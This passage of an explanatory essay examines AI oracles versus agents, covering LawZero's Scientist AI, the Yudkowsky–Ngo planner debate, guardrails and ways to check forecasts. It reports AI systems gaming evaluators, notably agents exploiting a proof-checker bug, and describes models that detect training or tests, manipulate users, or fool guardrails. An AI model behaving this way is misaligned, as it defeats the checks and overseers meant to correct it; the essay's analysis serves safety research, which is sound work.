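LawZero has published much more theory than evidence from a working system. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that the work was under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales. The July paper does not test whether the new training method would preserve the abilities of ordinary language models. LawZero's research page features the 2025 proposal, the March overview and one set of experiments, none of which reports results from a complete Scientist AI predictor.

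Those experiments tested existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence it had been processing at the time. The models could easily tell, often with perfect scores. They could also learn to distinguish two kinds of disturbance. Developers have used one kind during training and have sometimes used the other during ordinary use. A model might therefore be able to notice when it is being trained, which a deceptive model would need to know. This supports LawZero's worry about current systems but doesn't show that its alternative works.

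A full test would be expensive because developers can't adapt a finished chat model. Scientist AI is supposed to start from a random network, because that has no coherent goals. Fine-tuning an existing model on rewritten data would be cheaper and could show whether the method improves honesty, but the model might keep goals it had already learned. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and hoped to reach hundreds of millions with government support. A version on the scale of the leading commercial models would cost billions.

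Bengio had become much more hopeful about AI safety by then, and told Goldman (2026), a reporter at *Fortune*, that his new research had shifted his outlook "by a big margin". He told Wiblin that this was mostly due to his mathematical work, and that Scientist AI might be both more capable and more honest than current systems. Wiblin was sceptical, because AI companies would presumably invest heavily in a method that improved their products. Bengio answered that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that companies were too focused on short-term competition to try a different approach. The July paper set out the mathematics, but companies still lack a demonstration that the method matches current systems.

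Critics also worry that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter, because commercial AI is advancing quickly. Bengio replied that even a 1% chance of human extinction would justify trying, and that it would be foolish to rely entirely on patching current systems. That is a good reason to fund the research, but it doesn't make the predictor likely to be ready in time. Bengio expects its first use to be as a guardrail that estimates the harm from other AI systems' actions. A predictor could do that job long before it could forecast the effects of a treaty over 50 years.

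## When the answer is a plan

If a government asks an oracle how likely an engineered pandemic is under each draft of the DNA treaty, it gets a probability for each draft. If it asks how to prevent such a pandemic, it gets one plan out of an enormous number the oracle could have recommended.

To choose one, the system generates candidate plans, predicts what would happen if people carried out each of them, and scores the results on some measure. If P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o under plan a, and V(o) is the value that the measure puts on o, the plan's score is the sum, over all outcomes, of

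P(o | a) × V(o)

The oracle returns the plan with the highest score. Suppose the measure gives 100 points to a future with no engineered pandemic by 2050 and 0 to a future with one. A treaty that leaves a 3% risk scores 97. A plan that leaves a 0.1% risk scores 99.9, so the oracle recommends that plan regardless of its other effects on the world.

None of this requires the system to act or want anything. One of the longest-running disputes about oracles is whether that makes a planner much safer than an agent.

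### Whether the search itself is dangerous

In a written debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky in September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo described a system that makes much better plans than people can, but only writes them down for people to look at. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked how it would select the plans. He argued that if a superintelligence designs molecular machines, it makes no obvious difference to safety whether it sends the DNA sequences to a laboratory directly or a person retypes them into an email.

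Yudkowsky imagined a faulty time machine that outputs whatever will actually lead to the most paperclips, to show that the danger doesn't depend on a scheming mind. The machine has no thoughts or desires, but if killing its operators would lead to more paperclips, its output will kill them. Some harmful actions do serve a goal, and a thorough enough search will find them. In Yudkowsky's words, "it is the search itself that is dangerous when it's a strong enough search". If a worldwide police state were the surest way to prevent engineered pandemics, a strong search for ways to prevent them would find it, and the plan would be no better if ministers carried it out.

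Ngo replied that planning differs from pursuing a goal. A system could work out the best plan for a situation described to it, even an imaginary one, without choosing its words to affect the real world. Like the first of the two paperclip machines described earlier, it would look for a plan that works, not for text that persuades. Yudkowsky granted that such a planner could exist and might be noticeably less dangerous, but he doubted that training would reliably produce one and pointed out that anybody could describe the actual world to it. Commenting on Ngo in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he added that a plan-writer becomes an agent as soon as someone adds a switch that sends its outputs to a motor.

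The switch shows how similar the two machines are inside, but people still have to connect it. Until they do, a planner of Ngo's kind has no reason to make its plans persuasive, and its readers can reject them. The remaining risk is that they accept a plan that does harm.

Ngo also suggested that training could make a planner spend 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system designing molecular machines would still be lethal if it spent 1% of its time on how to kill its operators. To be safe, it would have to spend too little time to finish the thought. Ngo then proposed asking how much extra reward a system would get in training from modelling people, compared with getting better at engineering. If modelling people added little, training might never build that skill. Yudkowsky objected that skills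 learned for one task carry over to others. Natural selection favoured toolmaking and scheming, and the resulting brains could also build nuclear reactors, which it had never selected for.

Ngo's reply helps a long-run planner less than it helps an engineer. A system can design a heat-resistant alloy while knowing almost nothing about people, but whether a treaty works depends on the people who sign it, enforce it and try to evade it. Training a system to plan treaties would directly reward it for predicting what persuades governments.

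On the other hand, the government may not need such a strong search. Rohin Shah (2022), another AI safety researcher, says Yudkowsky's argument is about "high-impact, world-rewriting plans", because Yudkowsky expects the world to be destroyed unless somebody uses AI to take one decisive step first. Ngo expected narrower systems to become superhuman at mathematics, programming and many kinds of science before they became dangerous, much as AI had mastered chess, Go and protein folding without general intelligence. If he is right, a fairly safe system could find a range of useful plans. Neither Yudkowsky nor Ngo proposed an experiment to show how wide that range is.

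### Omitted values, exploited errors and unexplained steps

A plan can go wrong because the measure leaves out something people value. The pandemic measure above gives no weight to privacy, so a plan that puts a camera in every home scores better than one without cameras that leaves slightly more risk. Officials would notice the cameras and add privacy to the measure. The next plan might sacrifice something nobody had thought to mention, such as the freedom to work on a cure for a rare disease. Each revision removes only the losses that people can recognise when they read the plan.

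A plan can also look good because the forecast for it is wrong, even if the predictor has no bias. Suppose a system estimates the value of several equally good plans, with independent random errors that are as likely to make an estimate too low as too high. The system picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is usually one it has overestimated. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

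| Plans compared | Average overestimate of the best-looking plan, if all are equally good | True quality of the best-looking plan, if plans vary as much as the errors do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 |

The last column is more encouraging because a wider search finds better plans when their quality really differs, here by about one unit around an average of zero. The estimate is still twice the true quality on average, so a plan that appears to be worth 4.6 units is worth about 2.3. If the plans were equally good, the system would need errors less than half as large to compare 1,000 of them with no more overestimation than when comparing 10. Reducing errors that much by averaging independent pieces of evidence would take over four times as much evidence.

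A predictor that can estimate its own errors can correct for this. In the last column, it would halve every estimate. The ideal version of Scientist AI would do so automatically. But the correction is only as good as the predictor's estimate of its errors, which is hardest to get right for plans unlike anything in its data. If 100 familiar plans have typical errors of half a unit, 100 strange ones have typical errors of two units, and all are equally good, then without a correction the best-looking familiar plan gets an estimate about 1.3 units too high, and the best-looking strange one about 5. The system will therefore almost always recommend one of the strange plans.

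Rare blunders are worse, because a wider search can then lead to a worse plan as well as a worse estimate. Suppose the predictor misses a fatal side effect in one plan in 1,000 and rates that plan above every sound one. A search of 10 plans then has a 1% chance of returning a fatal plan, a search of 1,000 has a 63% chance, and a search of 10,000 is almost certain to return one. For a search of 1,000 plans to carry only a 1% risk, the predictor would have to make such blunders a hundred times less often.

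Finally, a plan may contain steps whose purpose nobody can see. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a later edition of Yudkowsky's 2022 essay, compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They could build the machine from the drawing, but they would not know why the air came out cold, because the design depends on physical laws they had not discovered. A treaty plan might likewise require every member state to buy its laboratory enzymes from two particular firms. That could be a way to track who is making DNA, or it could give one country control of the supply. Officials would need an explanation they could test to find out which it was, because they couldn't learn this by adding privacy protections to the measure or improving the forecasts.

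### Getting plans from a less powerful search

People could write the plans themselves and ask the oracle only to forecast the results. They would know why each step was there, and they would probably write about ten serious drafts rather than a million. An accurate forecaster also lacks a property that makes powerful agents so worrying, which is that they change their outputs to get round whatever people do to stop them. A truthful forecast stays fixed by the evidence. (Forecasts that affect their own accuracy are an exception.)

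The drawback is that the oracle can't suggest anything new. In the table, the best-looking of 10 plans is worth less than half as much as the best-looking of 1,000. Officials may also undo the protection without noticing. If they revise a draft 1,000 times, keeping each change that improves the forecast, they are doing the wide search by hand. The damage would be smaller than in the table, because the oracle's forecasts for similar drafts share most of their errors, but the final forecast would still be too optimistic.

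The oracle could instead look for flaws in plans that people write. An objection is usually easier to assess than a whole plan because it points to one clause and one way it could fail. But a critic that searches a thousand possible objections for the most alarming one will tend to exaggerate, for the same reason that a planner exaggerates a plan's benefits. The critic can also influence which plan is chosen. If it raises frightening objections to seven of eight drafts, officials will probably adopt the eighth. A government that used an oracle this way would reject some good plans because of false alarms, and would still have to think of every option itself.

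A third approach, which AI researchers call quantilisation, lets the machine search but keeps it close to what people already do. It might generate 1,000 plans of the sort that competent officials write, then choose at random from the 100 that look best instead of taking the top one. Any kind of plan is then at most ten times as likely to be chosen as it would be if the machine picked at random from all 1,000. If on average one plan in 1,000 hides a fatal side effect, the chance of choosing such a plan is at most 1%, compared with up to 63% for taking the top one.

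The average true quality of the chosen plan falls from 2.3 to about 1.2, which is hardly better than picking the best-looking of ten human drafts. The method also assumes that ordinary plans are fairly safe. This is reasonable for hospital management but much less so for policies on transformative AI, where doing what governments usually do could be the fatal mistake.

### The open agency architecture

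A more ambitious proposal has people negotiate over plans whose effects the system has mapped for them. David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, separates three jobs that an ordinary agent mixes together: learning how the world works and what people want, planning on that basis, and acting. The work would go roughly as follows:

1. AI modellers turn scientific data into a formal model of the world that people can read and review, as programmers review one another's code.
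2. Other AI services help representatives of different groups to state what they want in the language of that model. Some look for futures that meet everything stated so far but that people would hate, which brings out what the statements omitted.
3. A planner searches for policies, while a simulator looks for ways each policy could go wrong.
4. A bargaining program works out how each policy would affect each group, and picks one that nobody could improve for one group without making it worse for another.
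5. The representatives read reports on that policy and on what would happen without it, then decide, perhaps by a weighted vote, whether to go ahead.

The full proposal ends with an AI system carrying out the policy, which would make that system an agent. A government that wanted only an oracle could stop using the AI after the vote and carry out the policy itself.

The design addresses each kind of bad plan. The planner uses a set of world models and judges a policy by how it does in the worst of them. If policy A scores 9, 8 and 1 in three models and policy B scores 6, 5 and 5, A has the better average but the planner chooses B. A plan that looks good because of an error in one model will usually look bad in another. For values, davidad hopes to find a limited set of conditions that rule out the worst outcomes and guarantee a minimum, such as everyone keeping at least their previous standard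 of living, rather than write down everything people care about. He compares these conditions to laws, which have reduced harm by setting clear limits. Because people understand the model, they should be able to trace why a step is in the plan.

This gives up a lot of speed and some ambition, since judging plans by their worst case excludes many good but uncertain ones. It also depends on unconfirmed hypotheses: that scientists can build a model that is both readable and accurate enough, that the limited conditions exist, and that computers can check policies against those conditions. davidad expects that a failure of any of these would show up before anyone used the system, so the project would fail without causing a catastrophe. That seems right if the model turns out to be too hard to build. It is less convincing if the model is finished but every version in the set leaves out the same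 mechanism, because the worst case would then leave it out too.

People who commented on the proposal also objected that finding a suitable policy may be as hard as building and aligning a general AI, and that a powerful planner would tend to exploit any gap in the formal conditions. *The Open Agency Model*, an essay that sets out a similar division of labour, allows models of any ability to fill the roles, so it doesn't avoid the first problem by keeping the parts weak. It relies instead on written plans, separate auditors and a readiness to reject poorly explained plans. If the planner needs general intelligence to find good plans, nearly all the danger could come from the planner itself.

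davidad later described his draft as largely outdated by Safeguarded AI, a programme he started at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). As he explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme then dropped its plan to fund specialised AI systems for this kind of work, because ordinary frontier models were gaining the necessary skills faster than he had expected. It now concentrates on tools for mathematical proof, and his leading idea for a demonstration is a firewall for power grids and other critical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page also lists an archived call for social scientists and lawyers to study how representative bodies could govern such systems. A working firewall would be a real achievement, but engineers can state exactly what a firewall must block. Nobody has tried the method on a policy that several governments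 disagree about.

### Whether people could check a plan that mattered

MIRI's *AGI Ruin* argues that people can't make a powerful planner safe by checking its plans. The essay considers "pivotal" uses of AI, which are strong enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. It gives destroying every advanced AI chip as an example of the power required, not as a recommendation. People can't do anything like this today, so a plan that would work must rely on knowledge the AI has and they lack, and without that knowledge they can't work out where the plan leads. The essay concludes that no pivotal output is "humanly checkable", and that an AI whose plans people can fully understand in advance must be much weaker than they are in the field those plans concern.

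The argument's weak step is to infer that people can't check a plan because they couldn't have found it. In mathematics, a simple program can confirm every line of a proof, even one that no human could have discovered. Yudkowsky accepted this in his debate with Ngo, and said that if a machine-readable proof could save the world, he would turn to that line of research at once, but he didn't believe that any theorem would. Software is a more practical case. Under ARIA's approach, an AI writes a program together with a proof, and a small trusted checker confirms that the program behaves as specified in every case, including untested ones. Governments could secure important systems this way without understanding how the AI found the code, although the proof covers only what the specification mentions.

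Treaty terms are a better counterexample for a strategist. A treaty with twenty clauses, each with two possible versions, has over a million possible drafts, far too many for diplomats to discuss. An oracle might find one that every government prefers to having no treaty, and each government could judge that draft against its own interests. When Ngo suggested that the United States and China might monitor AI projects together, Yudkowsky replied that the AI would be doing little of the work, and asked why people couldn't do it now. One reason could be the difficulty of finding acceptable terms. But Yudkowsky also thought that real governments would never agree to enough monitoring. If he is right, an oracle couldn't solve the problem by searching for better terms, because no draft with enough monitoring would be acceptable.

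People can also test a plan they don't understand, but the test may not reveal all of the plan's effects. The builders of the thirteenth-century air conditioner could run it in one room and feel the cold air. But many real air conditioners used gases that damaged the ozone layer, and a summer's trial in one room would not have revealed that. Many effects that matter when planning for the next century are just as slow to appear.

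MIRI also replies to these cases that people approve ordinary treaties without foreseeing every consequence, but nobody designed those treaties to deceive them. The essay notes that a person couldn't guarantee the effects of a plan written by someone equally clever who was trying to fool them. This is a good argument against relying on inspection when the planner may be hostile. It is weaker if the planner makes only honest mistakes, because a partial check has a fair chance of finding them. How much a government can rely on checking therefore depends on how confident it is in the planner's training.

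The plan also depends on how much time there is. The essay predicts that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five other developers will be able to. That leaves little time for trials or treaty talks and makes a single drastic plan look necessary. A government with twenty years could ask for a plan in reversible stages and see the results of the first stage before reading the second.

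## How an oracle becomes part of an agent

A government that carries out the first stage of an oracle's plan will want to know what to do next, so it reports the results to the oracle and asks again. Once it does this routinely, the answers steer events even though the oracle still only answers questions. A short computer program can run the same loop without any officials.

### The loop from answers to actions

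Suppose a DNA supplier's screening software has slowed down, and each order takes nine seconds to check. An engineer writes a scaffold to bring the delay below one second and connects it to a predictor. The scaffold repeats four steps:

1. It measures the current delay.
2. It lists the commands it is able to run.
3. For each command, it asks the predictor how likely the delay is to fall below one second within ten minutes if that command runs.
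4. It runs the command with the highest probability and includes the result in its next set of questions.

In the first round, the predictor gives 15% to restarting the server, 60% to installing a patch and 35% to adding a second server. The program installs the patch, and the delay falls to four seconds. In the next round, the predictor gives restarting 70%, because the patch takes full effect only after a restart. The program restarts the server, the delay falls to 0.8 seconds and the loop stops.

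Much of the loop's power comes from repetition. If each round has an independent 30% chance of success, ten rounds have about a 97% chance of at least one success. The loop also works around obstacles. If somebody deletes the patch, the program picks another command, whereas a printed recommendation for the engineer to install the patch would stay the same.

A ministry can run the same loop with people in place of the code. Suppose it wants fewer unscreened DNA orders. Every month it asks the oracle which measure would reduce them most, and it always adopts that measure. In January the oracle recommends fining suppliers. Some customers turn to foreign suppliers, so in February it recommends customs checks. Customers then order short strands and join them at home, so in March it recommends a register of everyone who buys the enzymes for joining DNA. By December the ministry is monitoring most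 of the country's biologists. Nobody decided whether this monitoring was worthwhile, because each month's question was only about unscreened orders.

Both loops are agents by the definition used so far, because they select outputs for their effects on the world. The program chooses commands that shorten the delay, and the ministry and its oracle together choose policies that reduce unscreened orders. Officials slow the second loop and could stop it, but their ability to stop it has no effect if they follow every recommendation. The predictor inside each loop need not be an agent.

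### Whether the oracle itself is an agent

In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues take a broader view of agency. They argue that a question-answering machine that interacts with a persistent world is an agent whose actions are text. It has less control than other agents and fewer ways to act, but it can still influence what happens next. If its goal is to minimise its future errors, it has the incentive described earlier to make the future more predictable, and another to manipulate users into asking questions with more predictable answers. The ministry's oracle, for example, might steer officials away from questions about terrorism and towards questions about vaccine licences.

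*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes Scientist AI, accepts that an oracle may count as an agent that acts through its users. It adds that the oracle's influence on them would be concerning if the system had goals about the real world.

The usual reply is that an honest oracle's answers do not depend on how people will use them. Suppose the engineer reverses the program so that it runs the command with the lowest probability. An honest predictor would still give the patch 60% in the first round, and the program would pointlessly restart the server. A predictor with the goal of a short delay would anticipate the reversal and give the patch the lowest probability so that the program would run it. The honest predictor's answers are equally useful to a program that repairs the service and one that keeps it slow, so the goal is in the program rather than the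 predictor.

The two sides are partly using "agent" in different senses. Genewein and colleagues use it for anything whose outputs affect a world it keeps interacting with. This usage draws attention to the channel through which an oracle with goals could do harm. But not every oracle whose answers people act on is as dangerous as other agents. The repair program looks for another way when someone tries to stop it, while the predictor won't change its figures to defeat them.

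The reply doesn't always hold, because people can ask an oracle for an agent. The truthful answer to "Which control program would be most likely to keep the delay short?" is the code for an agent. If the engineer runs that code, the engineer is running an agent, even though the oracle chose its answer only for accuracy. Many people would want to use an oracle this way.

### A test for agency

One way to separate these cases is to ask whether an answer changes when only its consequences change.

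Suppose officials have 400 past DNA orders and ask the oracle how likely each buyer was to be hiding a dangerous sequence. For each order, they toss a coin. If it lands heads, they archive the answer. If it lands tails, they ban the buyer if the answer is above 20%. They tell the oracle which rule applies before it answers. Because the orders are in the past, the answers can't change whether a buyer was hiding a dangerous sequence. The officials use a coin because if they chose the rule themselves, the threat of a ban would be evidence that they already suspected the buyer.

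If the answers average about 12% under both rules, the test has found no sign that the possibility of a ban affects the oracle's answers. If they average 12% for the archive and 7% when a ban is possible, and chance can't explain the gap, the oracle is choosing its answers for their effects. Questions about the future need more care, because an honest forecast should change if a ban would change the outcome. Officials can allow for this by specifying the action in the question, for example by asking how likely the buyer is to order again if the ministry imposes a ban.

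The repair program is an agent by this test because its commands change when their consequences change. The ministry's loop and LawZero's scaffold are also agents by this test, the scaffold when it picks the least harmful of several self-consistent forecasts.

Bengio and colleagues use a symmetry condition that is mathematically related to this test. It requires that swapping two futures that are interchangeable on all the evidence about the past doesn't affect the predictor's answers. In their example of a number that moves up and down, a predictor that meets the condition could still steer the number to zero. Their second example rules this out by putting the positions on a ring, like the hours on a clock, and choosing the starting point at random. Every hour is then interchangeable with every other, so a predictor that meets the condition can't drive the number towards any particular hour.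 Bengio and colleagues present the condition as a specification, not a practical test, because catching a violation would require finding a symmetry that affects the relevant events.

The coin-toss test is easier to run but gives stronger evidence when an oracle fails than when it passes. An oracle that passes might have no preference about bans but a strong one about a decision in 2040, or it might have recognised the test. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the most advanced AI systems already recognise when people are testing them and behave differently.

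### The dispute over tool AI

People were arguing about whether AI should carry out its own recommendations long before language models made it easy for AI to do so. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, for overlooking what he called tool AI. Google Maps, for example, calculates the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky thought a much more general AI could work the same way, by calculating which action would do best on some measure and explaining the result instead of acting on it. He pointed out that the software he knew of already worked like this.

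Yudkowsky replied the following month that route-finding is an unusually easy case, because a route has an obvious measure of quality, such as travel time. With a more general plan, the system would have to choose which of countless consequences to show, so it would need to know what people care about. Leaving the last step to a person would not remove this difficulty.

Events have partly supported both of them. The language models of the early 2020s mostly produced text for people to read, and they showed that AI could be general and useful while leaving people to act on its output. They also learned much of what people care about from text, which made Yudkowsky's difficulty less severe than it had seemed, though a summary can still leave out the consequence that matters most. But developers soon turned these models into agents by giving them a set of commands, running them in a loop and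 training them on whole tasks.

By 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were selling agents that could use websites or write and run code. Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of September 2025 found that the share of conversations in which people delegated a complete task to its model Claude had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months. These figures cover only one company's users, and delegating a task can simply mean asking for a finished essay, but they show people giving up some of the step-by-step control that Karnofsky had in mind.

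The writer Gwern Branwen predicted the move to agents in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that agents do better in use because waiting for a person slows a system down. If an AI takes 1,000 steps a day and a person needs five minutes to approve each one, approving one day's steps takes about 83 hours. He also argued that agents learn and reason better because they can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to work on a problem.

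The argument about use has held up well. Genewein and colleagues cite two examples from 2026. In one, AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. In the other, AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted patches for them. Both would have taken far longer if a person had had to approve every step.

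The commercial pressure to remove human checking should also grow as computing gets cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold a year. Suppose a task now takes $100 of computing and $100 of human checking, so removing the person would halve the cost. After three years of fourfold falls, the computing would cost about $1.60, and removing the person would save 98%. The checking would still cost $100, but a company that kept it would have far higher costs per task than a rival that had dropped it.

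Gwern's argument about learning is less of a problem for oracles. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) calls an oracle "agentic" if it can manage its own work towards a goal, by breaking up the problem, checking partial results and deciding when to stop, or if it has access to an environment, such as files, databases or the web. By this definition, forecasting systems that split up questions and search for news are already agentic, even though they give users only a probability.

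An oracle can therefore get many of the benefits Gwern described by controlling only its own research. For example, a government can let an oracle choose which treaties to read without letting it negotiate one. The oracle would still miss anything that only a new experiment could reveal, unless people ran the experiment for it. Its builders would also have to limit what it can do while searching, since a system that can send messages or run code online can affect the world before it gives an answer.

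In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that very capable AI need not be a single agent. He expected a large collection of services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources, and some developing new services. Together they could do whatever people wanted from a superintelligence, without any single system having long-term goals of its own.

Commercial AI partly resembles Drexler's picture, since companies pay for models by use and most agents stop when they finish a task. But a few general models do much of the work that Drexler would give to specialised services. Limited tasks also don't always keep a group of agents under control. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents had to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One discovered that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace a hard problem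 with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to punish the cheats.

According to Genewein and colleagues, real incidents in 2026 followed a similar pattern. When ordinary methods failed, groups of agents began to coordinate and look for solutions that their automatic evaluators weren't designed for. None of this required a unified agent with a plan for the world, so Drexler may still be right that people can avoid building one. But people need to supervise a collection of services as a whole, as well as limit each part.

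Of the four, Gwern best predicted what companies would do. Genewein and colleagues expect the trend to continue. They accept that AI could reach superhuman performance without being an agent, but think the systems with the greatest impact will probably be autonomous agents.

### Competition from agents

If one country builds an honest oracle and its officials consider every answer carefully, a rival could still build an agent that acts faster, and the oracle could make that easier. Anyone with access could ask it which training method would produce the most capable agent. They could also use it as the predictor in their own agent's loop, which only requires it to give probabilities. A filter on dangerous questions would catch some of these uses, but a question about restarting a server looks the same whether a person or a program will act on the answer.

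The risk increases with the number of organisations that have an oracle. If ten organisations each have an independent 10% chance per year of connecting theirs to a dangerous loop, the chance that at least one does is 65% in the first year and over 99% within five years. Confining each oracle perfectly wouldn't help, because the organisations themselves would be passing its answers to the outside world.

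In response, a single cautious group could use the only oracle for a few months to find a way of preventing dangerous agents, before anyone else catches up. The group would have to keep its lead and find an answer quickly, which would leave little time for the slow, reversible policies that are easiest to check. Everyone else would have to trust the group with an enormous advantage.

### Predictors as guardrails and parts of agents

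LawZero's approach is to put an honest predictor inside the agents that companies are building anyway. Lu and Bengio describe a system in which the scaffold holds the goal and proposes actions, such as installing a software patch, while the predictor forecasts their consequences. These forecasts could help in the case of the slow screening software, for example if the program can also turn the screening off.

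| Command | Chance that the delay falls below one second | Chance that it does and every order is still screened |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the server | 15% | 15% |
| Install the patch | 60% | 58% |
| Add a second server | 35% | 35% |
| Turn off the screening | 99% | 0% |

The original program would turn off the screening, even though the predictor falsified none of its figures. A guardrail would use the predictor to estimate the harm from that command, then block the command. A better-designed program would base its choice on the last column and install the patch.

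Bengio proposes using the predictor first as a guardrail and later as the basis for an agent. He told 80,000 Hours that people could build the agent by asking the predictor how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Wiblin said critics used to object that an oracle would be too easy to turn into an agent this way, and asked whether Bengio wanted to do so while keeping some of the original model's safety. Bengio said yes, and that the important point was to prevent reward hacking, in which a system finds ways to score well without doing what people wanted.

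The hard part is finding actions worth asking about. If an agent considers 50 actions at each of 20 steps, it has to ask 1,000 questions, and the best action may not be among the 50. So developers would probably train another model, called a policy, to propose good actions. Bengio warns that a policy much smarter than its guardrail could learn to propose actions that the guardrail wrongly classifies as safe, similar to how people find prompts that get past a chat model's restrictions.

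As remedies, he proposes having the predictor estimate how reliable each of its answers is, and training the policy with a modified version of the predictor's method. An agent could then reject any action for which the predictor rated its answer unreliable. That should block many strange proposals, but not those for which the predictor gives a wrong answer and rates it reliable.

The modified training is harder to assess. LawZero forbids rewarding the predictor for the consequences of its answers, whereas an agent is useful because its actions have the consequences people want. Bengio said in April 2026 that similar mathematics could give an agent the same kind of guarantee. But the July paper by Bengio and colleagues proves its bound only for the predictor, and leaves safety cases for agents built around the predictor to future work. The paper also notes that an agent needs a cautious default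 for when the guardrail rejects an action. An oracle can stay silent, but a program that stops halfway through installing a patch might leave the screening service broken. Bengio's claim that an honest predictor can become a safe agent is plausible in outline, but no proof or demonstration has been published so far.

Even a successful design would have to compete with agents that lack it. Wiblin suggested that a leading company would have little reason to move 20% of its staff to an untested method, while one falling behind might be more willing to gamble. Bengio found this plausible, but neither named a company that might do it. Bengio also acknowledged that someone could remove the guardrail or tell an AI to fend for itself.

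For these reasons Bengio wants an international agreement as well as better engineering. In the simplest version, countries that develop advanced AI would promise to develop it safely, to share the benefits and not to use it to dominate others. A few lines of code can put an honest predictor inside an agent, so inspectors enforcing the safety promise would need to check what a company had connected its predictor to, as well as how it had trained it.

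## Checking answers that people cannot fully verify

Inspectors can find out how a company trained its predictor and what it connected the predictor to, but officials can't tell from that whether a particular answer is right. For many long-run questions, nobody can check the answer directly, so officials have to rely on indirect checks. The simplest assumes only that people can verify some of the answers. Others assume that different oracles make different mistakes, that a judge can recognise the better argument, or that a later system will deserve more trust than today's.

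### Random verification

Suppose an oracle has answered thousands of factual questions for the DNA treaty, such as which laboratories own a certain machine. Inspectors check 1,000 randomly chosen answers and find no mistakes. If the true error rate were 0.3%, the chance of finding none would be about 5%, since 0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05. The inspectors can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%.

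But a strategy that rests on 500 such answers may still contain one or two errors. At an error rate of 0.3%, there is a 78% chance that at least one is wrong. To show with the same confidence that this chance is below 5%, inspectors would have to check about 29,000 answers without finding a mistake.

Random checks can also catch deliberate lies, as long as the oracle can't predict which answers inspectors will check. If inspectors check one answer in ten, they have an 88% chance of catching a system that lies 20 times, but only a 10% chance of catching one that lies once. Random checks are therefore much better at exposing repeated lying than a single lie about a decision that people can't reverse.

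A more serious limitation is that a sample gives evidence only about the kinds of questions inspectors could have sampled and checked. They can find out who owns a machine today, but not whether the treaty will bind 80 states in 2060. If they can check only 300 of the strategy's 500 answers, all of the other 200 could be wrong even if those 300 are correct. The oracle may be less accurate on the 200 because it has less data about such questions. If it is hiding a goal, it may answer honestly only when people can check.

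### Consistency tests

People can test forecasts about the distant future without waiting for the outcome, because the probabilities of related events have to fit together. Suppose the oracle gives a 40% chance that inspectors find a member state in breach of the treaty by 2040. If they do, it gives a 30% chance that the treaty binds at least 80 states in 2060, and if they don't, 70%. The overall chance for 2060 must then be

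0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 54%

If the oracle answers 65% when someone asks it directly, at least one of its four figures is wrong, though the test doesn't show which.

Language models often fail such tests. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about the daily returns of shares, with each question in a separate session. They measured inconsistency by the guaranteed profit available from betting against a model's probabilities. One model gave a 40.00% chance that a return would fall in one range and a 38.33% chance that it would fall in the neighbouring range, but an 81.67% chance that it would fall in either, when the two chances add up to 78.33%. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% of the amount staked for the most consistent model to 20% for the least. In further tests on the most consistent model, inconsistency grew when questions linked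 several days or shares, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. Both findings matter for planners, whose questions are closely linked and come with a lot of background.

The results depend on the test, however. Most of the models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) did very well on two simple measures of consistency.

Consistency is also some evidence of accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied ten such rules to models of that year and found that the more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The correlation was above 0.9 for some rules, but others were of little use for judging accuracy. The researchers also released 3,000 tests on questions that resolve in 2028, which should help show whether the relationship holds over several years. But a forecaster can be consistent and completely wrong,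 as in Andrews and Sarkar's example of one who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150%.

Developers can remove inconsistencies without making forecasts much better. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) started with a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 that could search for news. They took questions from ForecastBench, had another language model write a group of related questions around each one, and put them all to the forecaster. They then trained a smaller model to read the forecaster's reasoning on all the questions in a group and revise the probabilities together. The table compares this method with others. The middle column covers sets of events in which exactly one must happen, so their probabilities should add up to 100%.

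| Method | Change in inconsistency | Change in Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −86% | −9.3% |
| Average of ten forecasts per question | −42% | −6.6% |
| Mathematical adjustment to the nearest consistent figures | −100% | −2.8% |
| Language model without the special training | −100% | +4.0% |

The last method produced perfectly consistent forecasts that were less accurate than the originals. When Yuan and colleagues hid the reasoning from their trained model, its improvement in accuracy fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. This suggests most of the benefit came from re-examining the evidence rather than making the forecasts consistent.

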